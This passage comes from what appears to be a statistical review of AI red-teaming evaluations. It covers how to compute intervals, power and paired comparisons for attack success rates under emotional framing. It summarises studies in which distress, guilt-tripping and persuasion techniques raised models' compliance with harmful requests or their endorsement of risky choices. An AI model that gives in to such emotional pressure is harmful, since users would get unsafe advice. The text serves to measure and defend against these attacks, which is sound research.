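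Counting each turn as an independent result can change a safety claim considerably. If 50 conversations of eight turns each produce no harmful reply, the upper bound is 5.8%, based on 50 results. Treating the 400 replies as independent would wrongly lower it to 0.75%. Similarly, the 18 conversations per condition in the study by Shin and colleagues provide at most 18 independent results, however many turns each one had.

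Readers can check the unit only if the tester reports it. In nine public documents on major models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with enough detail to tell how dependent the results were on one another.

### Clustering and the design effect

Results are clustered when those from the same request, template or conversation tend to be more alike than results from different ones. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if two results from the same cluster are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if results from the same cluster always match.

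Its effect on the standard error follows from the variance of a sum. Take m results from one cluster, each with variance σ² and correlation ρ with every other. Their sum has variance mσ² from the individual results plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than it would be if the results were independent. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If 100 messages use ten templates, ten messages each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the messages carry as much information as about 53 independent ones. Using 53 instead of 100 in Wilson's formula widens the interval for a 20% rate from 13%–29% to about 11%–33%.

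Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate, and that the exact interval shouldn't use an effective sample size at all, because it is defined for whole numbers of independent trials. Kaur advises reporting the exact interval for the actual counts alongside an interval from a model that accounts for the clustering. Clustering also makes a run with no successful attacks more likely by chance, so the 3/n bound is then too low.

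A tester can calculate a clustered standard error from the data without estimating ρ first. Miller gives the formula

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)],

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different results i and j in the same cluster. If two results in a cluster are both above average or both below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If results in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

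Miller applied this to results from Anthropic models. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. It was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains each mathematics question in ten languages, much as a safety test might include each request in ten wordings. With ten results per question, that ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28.

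### When there are few clusters

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examines the effect of drawing many test questions from only a few sources. The study used a small mathematics model and GSM-Symbolic, a collection that turns each school mathematics question into many versions, for example with different names and numbers. Every test had 100 problems, but Qiu varied how many original questions they came from and drew 1,000 tests for each number.

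| Patterns × problems per pattern | Actual standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about as wide in every row because its formula uses only the number of problems. With ten patterns, this interval missed the true score about half the time. A bootstrap that resamples whole patterns accounts for clustering and did much better. However, ten patterns were too few to estimate how much patterns differ, and clustered standard errors have the same weakness.

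The correlation ρ was high in this test, at about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the projects accounted for only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. A tester therefore can't use a ρ measured on another kind of test, and Qiu doesn't claim that ρ carries over between models either.

Estimating ρ from other data can help if those data are similar. Qiu estimated ρ on 15 other mathematics questions and multiplied the ordinary interval's width by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). On tests with ten patterns, this raised coverage for the single-try rate to 93%. With the same correction, coverage for the any-of-16 rate reached only 76%, so a correction that works for the single-try rate may fail for an any-of-k rate.

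### Templates, requests and repeats

In a test of emotional framing, results can cluster by request and by template at once. Suppose the tester applies W templates to I requests and collects R replies to each combination. The score of one reply is then the sum of five parts:

score = overall average + template + request + interaction + draw.

The template part is how much more or less effective one template is than the average template, and the request part is the same measure for requests. The interaction accounts for combinations that are unusually effective, such as a plea about a sick child attached to a medical question. The draw is the difference between one reply and the average reply to the same text.

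Each part varies independently, so their variances add. The average over the whole test includes W template parts, I request parts, I × W interactions and I × W × R draws. Since averaging k independent values divides their variance by k, the variance of the measured rate is

σ²_template/W + σ²_request/I + σ²_interaction/(IW) + σ²_draw/(IWR).

More requests or repeats do not shrink σ²_template/W, which stays at its full size, σ²_template, when the tester uses only one template.

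Suppose the variances are 0.0025 for templates, 0.06 for requests, 0.03 for interactions and 0.0675 for draws. These invented values add up to 0.16, the variance of a single result when the success rate is 20%. The template variance means that success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across templates. The table compares ways to allocate 1,000 calls to the model.

| Templates | Requests | Repeats | Standard error |
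|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 5.9 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 (a different 100 for each template) | 1 | 2.0 |

The naive formula, √(0.16/1,000), gives a standard error of 1.3 points in every row. For a measured rate of 20%, that implies an interval of 17.5% to 22.5%, but the correct interval for one template and ten repeats is about 8% to 32%.

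Clustering by request doesn't account for variation between templates. With one template, 100 requests and ten repeats, it gives a standard error of 3.1 points instead of 5.9, because the template raises or lowers every result together and this shift doesn't show up in the differences between requests. With ten templates, clustering by request alone gives about 2.6 points and clustering by template alone about 1.9, while the correct figure is 3.1.

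The calculation should include the template term if the claim is about emotional appeals in general, but not if the claim is only that a model complied with 20% of requests under these ten templates. This is like the distinction between generalized and benchmark accuracy. If the tester used W templates from a fixed list of T, and the claim is about that list, the term is multiplied by 1 − W/T. Qiu found that leaving out such corrections made predictions 13% to 35% off.

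### Dividing a budget

In the illustration, extra calls are best spent on more templates, then more requests, then more repeats, but this order depends on the variances. With 100 requests, the template and request terms are about equal at four templates (0.0025/4 ≈ 0.06/100). A tester with fewer than four templates would gain most from writing another, and one with many more from finding new requests. If templates differed by only 1 point instead of 5, replacing ten repeats of one template with ten templates would reduce the standard error from 3.3 points to 2.7, which may not be worth the effort of writing them.

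A small pilot can provide the variances. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used this method on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with four versions of the prompt. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the estimated score, so the resulting plan was to use all the available questions before adding prompts. In the illustration above, by contrast, the template accounts for 72% of the variance when only one template is used. The rewording studies described earlier suggest that wording can affect refusals too, but they don't give a template variance for emotional appeals.

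The templates also have to differ from each other. Ten light edits of one plea from a frightened parent are closer to one template than to ten, so they would make σ²_template look smaller than it is.

As Jordan's calculation suggested, repeating requests usually improves precision less than adding new ones. Miller gives the example of a test in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and asking it six times by five ninths. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. If the extra calls were used for new questions instead, doubling the number of questions would halve the variance, and asking six times as many would reduce it by five sixths.

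There are still good reasons to collect some repeats:

- The tester wants to report a flip rate, a noise floor, or an any-of-k or all-of-k rate for the same text.
- There are no more suitable requests or templates, for example because experts have to write each one.
- The tester wants to know how much of the variation comes from particular combinations of template and request, rather than from chance.

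One reply per combination isn't enough to separate the interaction from random variation between replies. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collects three runs because the noise floor can't be calculated from one. Estimating the overall standard error doesn't require this separation, so a tester who wants only the average can repeat a random sample of the combinations and send the others once.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* also points out that asking more questions doesn't reduce the error from a judge who favours one model's replies. This error would add another term to the formula above, divided by the number of judges.

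### Calculating and reporting the interval

A cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test. It then recalculates the rate, repeats both steps several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If templates and requests both matter, the tester has to draw both at random each time. This makes the interval slightly too wide but is much safer than ignoring one of them.

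*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library that computes Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and cluster bootstrap intervals. According to its documentation, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson methods assume independent results, so the user still has to choose the right unit of analysis.

A bootstrap can't measure variation that isn't in the data. Resampling a single template gives the same template every time, and resampling 100 refusals always gives an attack success rate of 0%. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from two software projects, the cluster bootstrap interval contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one project it never did.

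A hierarchical model estimates the variation between templates, requests and combinations together, usually on the log-odds scale so that predicted rates stay between 0 and 1. It can also include a prior, an assumption about how much templates are likely to differ. The prior matters when there are only a few templates. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with clustered questions, such a Bayesian model was the only method with correct coverage at every sample size. They generated the data from the same model, which gave it an advantage, but it generally did no worse than the normal approximation when they changed the assumptions. With one template, the width of the interval would depend almost entirely on the prior, so the tester should report the prior.

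Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, give a good example of how to report clustered data. In their benchmark, ProtectionBench, models choose between moving a person or animal in little danger and rescuing an object that is about to be damaged, such as a camera in shallow water. Many of the 285 prompts differ only in the breed of dog or the age of the person, so the researchers treat the 34 underlying situations as the independent units.

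To test the effect of wording, the researchers paraphrased every prompt and kept the 262 paraphrases that two model judges accepted, which still covered all 34 situations. On each of four models, they compared four responses to each paraphrase with four responses to the original prompt. For each model, they calculated the share of responses that put the person or animal first and the share of prompts for which at least one of four responses did. They resampled whole situations to get a 95% interval for the change in each measure between the originals and the paraphrases, and all eight intervals included zero.

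For one model, Jev 1.13, the share of responses that put the person or animal first fell from 78.6% to 73.0%, a change of −5.6 points with an interval of −22.3 to +9.8. Treating the 1,048 responses to each version as independent would have narrowed the interval to about −9.3 to −2.0, which suggests a clear effect of wording. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, but it doesn't show that paraphrasing made no difference to Jev, since it includes a drop of 22 points. Li and colleagues say only that they found no statistically reliable shift with these paraphrases, and that other rewordings might still have an effect.

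## How many trials show that one model is more robust than another?

Suppose model A fulfils 60 of 200 emotionally framed requests (30%), and model B fulfils 42 of a different 200 (21%). The Wilson intervals run from 24% to 37% for A and from 16% to 27% for B. The interval for the 9-point difference runs from 0.5 to 17.5 points. It excludes zero, so the results are evidence that the models differ, even though their separate intervals overlap.

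The published examples in this section come from attacks without emotional framing, exam questions, medicine and biology.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

When two measured rates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

In the example, the standard errors of the two rates are 3.2 and 2.9 points, so the standard error of their difference is 4.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 9 ± 8.5 points. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal, is about 0.04.

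If both rates have the same standard error s, their 95% intervals separate only when the rates differ by more than 3.92s (1.96s on each side). The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the rates differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. Requiring the separate intervals not to overlap therefore misses differences between 2.77s and 3.92s. In a simulation in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals from two identical populations overlapped 99.5% of the time, so this requirement had a false-positive rate of about 0.5% instead of 5%. Using 84% intervals came much closer to the usual test.

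*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, gives two shortcuts for readers who have only the separate intervals. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the two 95% intervals don't overlap, and it isn't significant if one interval contains the other estimate. If the intervals overlap but neither contains the other estimate, the difference itself has to be tested.

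### Sample sizes for two independent rates

A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference when the measured value lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, 80% of the values that the study might measure must lie beyond that threshold. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The true difference d must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

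d = 2.80 × √([p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/n).

Solving for n, the number of independent trials per model, gives

n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/d².

| True rates | Difference | Independent trials per model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 20 points | 80 |
| 20% and 10% | 10 | 200 |
| 50% and 40% | 10 | 390 |
| 10% and 5% | 5 | 430 |
| 20% and 15% | 5 | 900 |
| 2% and 1% | 1 | 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5 | 4,700 |

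For 90% power, these trial counts rise by about a third. If results are clustered, the tester also has to multiply the counts by the design effect.

A twofold difference between two models' attack success rates takes far fewer trials to detect when the rates are high. If an emotional appeal raises one model's rate from 1% to 10% and another's from 0.5% to 5%, the second model is still half as vulnerable as the first, but a tester needs less than a tenth as many trials to detect the difference.

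Many safety tests are too small for the comparisons people make with them. If one model's true attack success rate is 20%, a test with 100 independent requests per model has 80% power only if the other model's rate is below about 7% or above about 38%. Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. If the true rates are 20% and 15%, a study with 100 requests per model has about a 15% chance of a significant result, and the measured difference must be at least 10 points, twice the true difference, to reach significance.

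### Giving both models the same requests

Some requests are easy to refuse and others are borderline for almost any model. If both models receive the same requests, their difficulty affects both rates and partly cancels out of the difference. Suppose two models each give one reply to the same 200 requests:

| | B fulfils | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A fulfils | 60 | 22 |
| A refuses | 8 | 110 |

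Model A fulfils 82 requests (41%) and model B fulfils 68 (34%). A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.15 and a confidence interval of −2.5 to 16.5 percentage points for the difference.

McNemar's test uses only the 30 requests on which the models disagree. If the models were equally robust, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either model, like a coin toss. The chance of 8 or fewer heads in 30 tosses is 0.8%, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.016. The paired interval for the difference runs from 1.7 to 12.3 points. Without pairing, the tester would have needed more than three times as many requests for the same precision.

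This exact version of the test is cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and a 5% limit on false positives. The exact test's false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it has less power to detect real differences. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which stayed within the 5% limit in every scenario. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value, which gives 0.011 for the 22 to 8 split.

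*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) pairs two versions of the same 100 attack prompts on one model. In one comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ASR fell from 52% to 28%, with an exact p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶. That value matches a split of 26 prompts that succeeded only in the first version and 2 only in the second. An unpaired test on the same rates gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴, so pairing made the p-value more than a hundred times smaller. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) compares aggregate attack rates and states that its tests are unpaired. When the compared conditions share prompts, an unpaired test usually has less power than a paired one.

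How much pairing helps depends on the correlation between the two models' results. Miller gives the formula

SE(paired)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation.

The correlation in the table above is 0.69. Pairing would not improve precision if the correlation were zero. Miller expects some positive correlation even between unrelated models, because the same questions tend to be hard for both.

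His sample-size example seems to contain an error. He assumes that two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12 and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and he gives the variance of the difference as 1/9. The formula gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 1/12 = 1/12. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power would then take about 730 questions, not the 969 he reports.

### Pairing when each request has several replies

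When each model gives several replies per request, a tester should average each model's results for each request and then subtract one model's average from the other's. If A fulfils a request in 3 of 5 attempts and B in 1 of 5, the difference for that request is 0.4. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of requests. The models don't need the same number of replies.

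A permutation test can compare the models using each request's average difference between A and B. It randomly flips the signs of these differences thousands of times and checks how often the overall difference is at least as large as the observed one. Chandrahas includes this test in his library. It would be a mistake to pair A's first reply with B's first, and so on, and enter all five pairs into McNemar's test. The order of the replies is arbitrary, and the test would count one request as five independent results.

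Miller's sample-size formula shows when extra replies are worthwhile. At 80% power and 5% error, the number of requests is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/d²,

where ω² is the variance between requests of the true difference between the models, σ² is the average variance of one draw, and K is the number of replies per request. The table assumes that σ² is 0.06 for both models, the rough value estimated earlier for Llama 3.1 8B on plain harmful requests at temperature 1. It also assumes an invented ω² of 0.02 and a true difference of 5 points.

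| Replies per request | Requests | Replies per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440 |
| 3 | 190 | 570 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,010 |

Sampling ten replies per request reduces the number of requests needed by more than three quarters but more than doubles the number of calls to each model. The trade is worthwhile only if requests are hard to produce, for example because experts have to write them.

Both models should also receive the same emotional templates. This removes from the difference in success rates any effect a template has on both models equally, but not an effect specific to one model. To generalize to emotional appeals as a whole, the analysis still has to account for how the difference varies between templates, as it would for a single model's success rate.

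### Can the common benchmarks detect a halving?

Kaur calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had 22.6% power, and HarmBench, with 400, had 18.7%. None of the eight reached 80% power, which would take about 3,679 prompts per model. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites were large enough.

These figures come from 8,000 simulated tests at each setting. Kaur drew a separate count of harmful replies for each model and compared the counts with a one-sided test, which can detect only a reduction. A two-sided test would need 4,670 prompts, and its power, by the formula above, would be about 15% for AdvBench and 13% for HarmBench. The harm rates are assumptions, so the audit shows what a suite of a given size could detect, not how well its prompts measure safety. One of the eight suites tests refusals of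 harmless prompts, and another is a multiple-choice test.

The simulation also assumes that prompts are independent. Kaur points out that benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts, and gives examples with an illustrative correlation of 0.1 within each family, which was not measured on AdvBench. With ten prompts per family, the design effect of 1.9 would reduce AdvBench's 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 270 and raise the requirement from 3,679 to about 7,000. With 25 per family, the requirement would be about 12,500. On the normal approximation, AdvBench's one-sided power would fall from 24% to 17% with families of ten and to 13% with families of 25.

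Another assumption makes her figures pessimistic. Drawing separate counts treats the models as if they had answered unrelated prompts, but they usually answer the same ones. Sharing prompts can also weaken the effect of clustering, because a paired test depends on how similar the differences between the models are within a family. If a family is hard for both models, much of the similarity within it cancels out when one model's results are subtracted from the other's.

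But even with ideal pairing, AdvBench would be too small. Suppose the two models have success rates of 1% and 0.5%, and the safer one never fulfils a prompt that the other refuses. They would then disagree on an average of 2.6 of the 520 prompts. The exact McNemar test gives a two-sided p-value below 0.05 only if there are at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. There would be that many about 5% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 1,600 prompts.

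### Comparing two emotion effects

To compare how sensitive two models are to emotion, the tester has to subtract one emotion effect from the other:

D = (A emotional − A neutral) − (B emotional − B neutral).

Each of the four rates adds its own variance. Suppose emotional framing raises A's rate from 10% to 20% and B's from 10% to 15%, so D is 5 points. The four variances for a single trial are 0.09, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.1275, which add up to 0.4675. Without pairing, the number of independent trials per cell is

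n = 7.85 × 0.4675/0.05² ≈ 1,470,

or nearly 5,900 replies in total. Detecting A's own emotion effect would take only about 200 trials per cell, and B's about 680.

Using the same requests in all four cells reduces these numbers. The tester computes D separately for each request and finds the standard error from the spread of those values. If each pair of the four results had a correlation of 0.5, about 740 requests would be enough, though each would still need four replies, one per cell.

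Testing each model separately and comparing the verdicts is not a substitute. With 300 independent trials per cell, and measured rates that match the true ones in this example, the results would be:

| Comparison | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A, emotional minus neutral | 10 points | 0.0005 |
| B, emotional minus neutral | 5 points | 0.06 |
| A's effect minus B's effect | 5 points | 0.2 |

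Emotional framing has a significant effect on model A but not on model B, yet the 95% interval for the difference between the effects runs from −2.7 to 12.7 points. The data are therefore compatible with equal effects or a slightly larger effect on B.

*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that two p-values can be far apart without a meaningful difference between the results. A p-value of 0.005 corresponds to an estimate 2.8 standard errors from zero, and a p-value of 0.2 to one 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the gap of 1.5 is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. Whether a result is significant can also depend on sample size alone. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives an example of two trials that both measure an effect of 3, but with standard errors of 2 and 1, so their p-values are 0.13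 and 0.003. If researchers test each model's result for significance separately, a model could look more robust just because they tested it on fewer requests.

The mistake is old and common. *the difference* (2005) describes it in a political scientist's talk and a psychology paper. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* reviewed studies that compared how males and females responded to a treatment, and found that only 29% of the analyses tested the difference between the responses. Most of the others compared the separate significance results for males and females.

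### Points or odds?

Even with unlimited data, which model is more sensitive can depend on the scale used. Suppose emotional framing raises model A's ASR from 2% to 8% and model B's from 30% to 45%. The effect is larger for B in percentage points (15 against 6), but larger for A in the odds of compliance, which grow by a factor of about 4.3 for A and 1.9 for B.

The scales give different results because the same change in log odds produces different changes in percentage points at different starting rates. An appeal that adds 1.5 to the log odds raises a rate of 1% to 4%, 50% to 82%, and 90% to 98%. A moderate effect therefore adds few points when the starting rate is near 0% or 100%. A model that fulfils 95% of neutral requests can't have an emotion effect above 5 points, however strongly emotion influences it.

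Percentage points are better for estimating how many extra harmful replies users would get, and log odds are better for studying how strongly an appeal shifts the model's decision. A tester should choose one scale in advance and report the four rates so that readers can calculate the result on the other. If the two scales give opposite answers, the tester has to state which one the claim is based on.

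Testers can also make this choice unintentionally through the software they use. Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which usually work in log odds for success-or-failure data. A significant interaction between model and emotion here is a difference in odds ratios. To get a result in percentage points, the tester has to convert the regression's predictions back to probabilities and compute D from those. Odds ratios are also undefined when a model refuses every neutral request, because the neutral odds are then zero.

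If both models refuse every request in its neutral form, adding borderline requests can avoid this floor by giving an emotional appeal more room to change the outcome. A very strong appeal can create a ceiling by succeeding against both models almost every time. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign of attacks has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and an 85% chance against a safe one. The safe model is then only 1.5 times as likely to resist, so resistance is weak evidence that a model is safe. If the campaign had only a 10% chance of succeeding against the safe model, that model would be nine times as likely to resist as the unsafe one.

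### Many models and many kinds of pressure

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. A study of six models under five kinds of pressure has 30 emotion effects to test. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 79% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false claim. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares them in order with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and accepts each claim until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted claims that are false. The tester finds the last p-value in the sorted list that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its position, and accepts the claims for that p-value and all those before it.

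Suppose tests of five kinds of pressure on one model give these p-values:

| Pressure | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Distress | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Urgency | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Affection | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Flattery | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Guilt and distress are significant under Holm's method, and urgency and affection are also significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method suits a published claim that one model is safer than another. Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, suits a search for pressures worth testing again on new requests, where a few false leads do little harm. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related, but Holm's doesn't.

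*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models on 250 prompts each and found significant differences for 14 of the 21 pairs. Because the study was exploratory, it did not correct for multiple comparisons. If all the models were equally robust, only about one of the 21 pairs would reach significance by chance, so many of the 14 differences are probably real. At least two would remain significant under Holm's method, since their p-values were below 0.001 and the strictest limit is 0.0024 (0.05/21). Planning for that limit instead of 0.05 nearly doubles the number of trials needed.

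A ranking implies a comparison of every pair of models. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, and applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had p-values of about 0.02 or 0.03 before the correction and were not significant after it. He had only the overall scores, so he couldn't compare the models question by question, which might separate more of them. Still, an attack test with a few hundred requests is very unlikely to rank similar models reliably.

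A range of ranks shows the uncertainty that a single position hides. If one of seven models is significantly worse than one other model and significantly better than two, it could rank anywhere from second to fifth. A bootstrap can also estimate ranks by resampling the requests, re-ranking the models each time, and recording how often each model takes each place.

The top-ranked model's result, like that of the best of many templates, is usually partly due to chance, so a tester should measure the model again on new requests. If seven models all have a true ASR of 20% and each receives 100 independent requests, the lowest measured rate will average about 15% and the highest about 25%.

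### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking the p-value repeatedly as data arrive makes false positives more likely, as testing many models does. Suppose a tester compares two equally robust models after every 100 requests, up to 500, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is then about 14% instead of 5%. Writing new emotional templates until one shows a significant difference between the models is the same mistake.

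The simplest solution is to fix the number of requests in advance and test once. If stopping early would save a lot of money, the tester can plan several checks and use a stricter significance threshold at each. With five equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%.

Kaur recommends that laboratories register the harm categories, sampling plan, detectable rates and decision criteria before the evaluation. Her reporting template also includes the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, chosen in advance, and the power to detect it. Power calculated afterwards from the measured difference would only restate the p-value.

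### Showing that two models are about equally robust

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two models are equally robust. In the unpaired analysis of the 200 requests, the p-value was 0.15, but the confidence interval included a true attack success rate 16 points higher for A than for B.

To show equivalence, a tester first chooses the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, called the margin. The models count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the difference in their attack success rates lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each of those limits. If the only concern is whether a new model is worse than an old one, it is enough for the upper end of the interval for the new model's rate minus the old one's to be below the margin.

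Showing that two models are equivalent often takes more data than showing that they differ. If both models have a true ASR of 20%, showing with 80% power that they are within 5 points of each other takes about 1,100 independent trials per model. If both have a true ASR of 10%, it takes about 620. Pairing reduces these numbers too. In a very large test, two models can be both significantly different and equivalent, for example if the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 1.5 points and the equivalence margin is 2 points.

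The equivalence margin should depend on how often the models comply. A margin of five percentage points might be reasonable for models that comply about 40% of the time, but it would let a tester call rates of 0.5% and 4% equivalent, even though one is eight times the other. For rare failures, it makes more sense to limit the ratio between the rates, for example by requiring the newer model's rate to be no more than 1.5 times the older model's. This takes far more requests, because the ratio of two low rates is hard to measure precisely.

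## What do published tests of emotional framing establish?

Published tests of emotional appeals seem to contradict one another. When Shin and colleagues added distress to conversations about risky decisions, five of six models became more encouraging. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, added hardship stories to loan applications, grade appeals and triage cases, and the decisions of the eight models they tested hardly changed. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, used classic persuasion techniques to raise average compliance with drug synthesis requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. Jordan found that a single technique raised compliance on some models and lowered it on others. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, got unsafe advice from three OpenAI models by guilt-tripping them.

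| Study | Appeal | Scenarios or requests | Wordings of the appeal for each | Repeats of each text | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Distress | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | Endorsement, 0 to 100 |
| Chun and Elkins | Hardship stories | 9 | 6 | 20 | 8 | Share of favourable decisions |
| Meincke and colleagues | Seven persuasion principles | 6 | 1 per principle | 500 | 3 | Compliance |
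| Jordan | Refused larger request (not emotional) | 60 | 1 | 10 | 9 | Compliance |
| Keeman and Keeman | Guilt-tripping | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Advice safety, 1 to 10 |

Only Meincke and colleagues measured something close to an attack success rate for clearly restricted requests, and most of their techniques aren't emotional. The other studies measured related outcomes, but a model could do badly on one outcome and well on another.

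### Distress and risky decisions

Shin and colleagues use three scenarios, each about an office worker with a weak case for a big change. One wants to live off essays that earn about $75 a month, another wants to borrow money for an online shop after one profitable month, and the third wants to emigrate with no job or visa plan.

The researchers wrote each scenario in three versions. The cold version gives all the facts in one message. The neutral version spreads them over several turns, and the distress version adds burnout, loneliness and desperation to those turns, with lines such as "I can only breathe when I write." At the end of all three versions, the user announces the decision and asks whether it's a good choice, the model answers, and the user demands to hear that it'll be fine. The judge scores the model's last two replies.

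Running this on six models, with six repeats at temperature 1.0, produced 324 conversations. Average endorsement rose from 18.6 in the neutral version to 31.5 in the distress version, an increase of 12.9 points (95% interval 6.1 to 19.7). The effect was positive and significant for every model except Claude Opus 4.8, whose score fell by 3.1 points.

These scores measure endorsement of a risky decision, not compliance with a harmful request. The users asked for reassurance about a legal choice, so the models had nothing to refuse. A model that endorses a distressed user's risky decision might still refuse to tell the same user how to make a weapon.

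The score could also rise without any change in the advice. The judge rated eight items from 0 to 4, and the total was rescaled to 100. Four items count towards endorsement (encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone), and the other four, which include warnings about money, count against it. If a model's tone went from cold to fully supportive and nothing else changed, its score would rise by 4/32, or 12.5 points, which is nearly the whole average effect. Item scores would show how much of the effect came from tone, but the published results give only the total.

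The distress may also be a reason, as in the earlier example of the dog trapped in a car. A person who is burnt out has a better case for leaving a job than one who isn't.

At first, truncated or empty replies made Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 look robust. Shin and colleagues found these faults by checking every conversation for completeness. They also found that a limit of 700 output tokens had cut off replies from four models mid-sentence.

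The choice of judge mattered less, though both judges were among the six models tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash's emotion effect was 19.8 points when it judged its own responses and 13.2 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. The same change of judge raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's effect from 22.6 to 25.2 points.

### Eighteen conversations from three scenarios

Shin and colleagues tested the effect of emotion on each model separately, so their results don't yet show that Claude Opus 4.8 differs from the others. The published figures are enough to test for a difference.

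Cohen's d is a difference in means divided by the standard deviation within each condition. Dividing GPT-5.4-mini's effect of 10.4 points by its d of 1.18 gives a standard deviation of 8.8 points. With 18 conversations in each condition, the standard error of the effect is

8.8 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 2.9 points.

The same calculation gives a standard error of 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.8. The two effects differ by 10.4 − (−3.1) = 13.5 points, with a standard error of √(2.9² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.9 points.

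| Model | Emotion effect | Standard error | Difference from Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +22.6 | 8.8 | 25.7 | 7.8 to 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +19.8 | 10.2 | 22.9 | 2.4 to 43.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14.8 | 4.4 | 17.9 | 7.9 to 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +13.2 | 2.9 | 16.3 | 8.7 to 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +10.4 | 2.9 | 13.5 | 5.8 to 21.2 |
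| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.1 | 2.6 | – | – |

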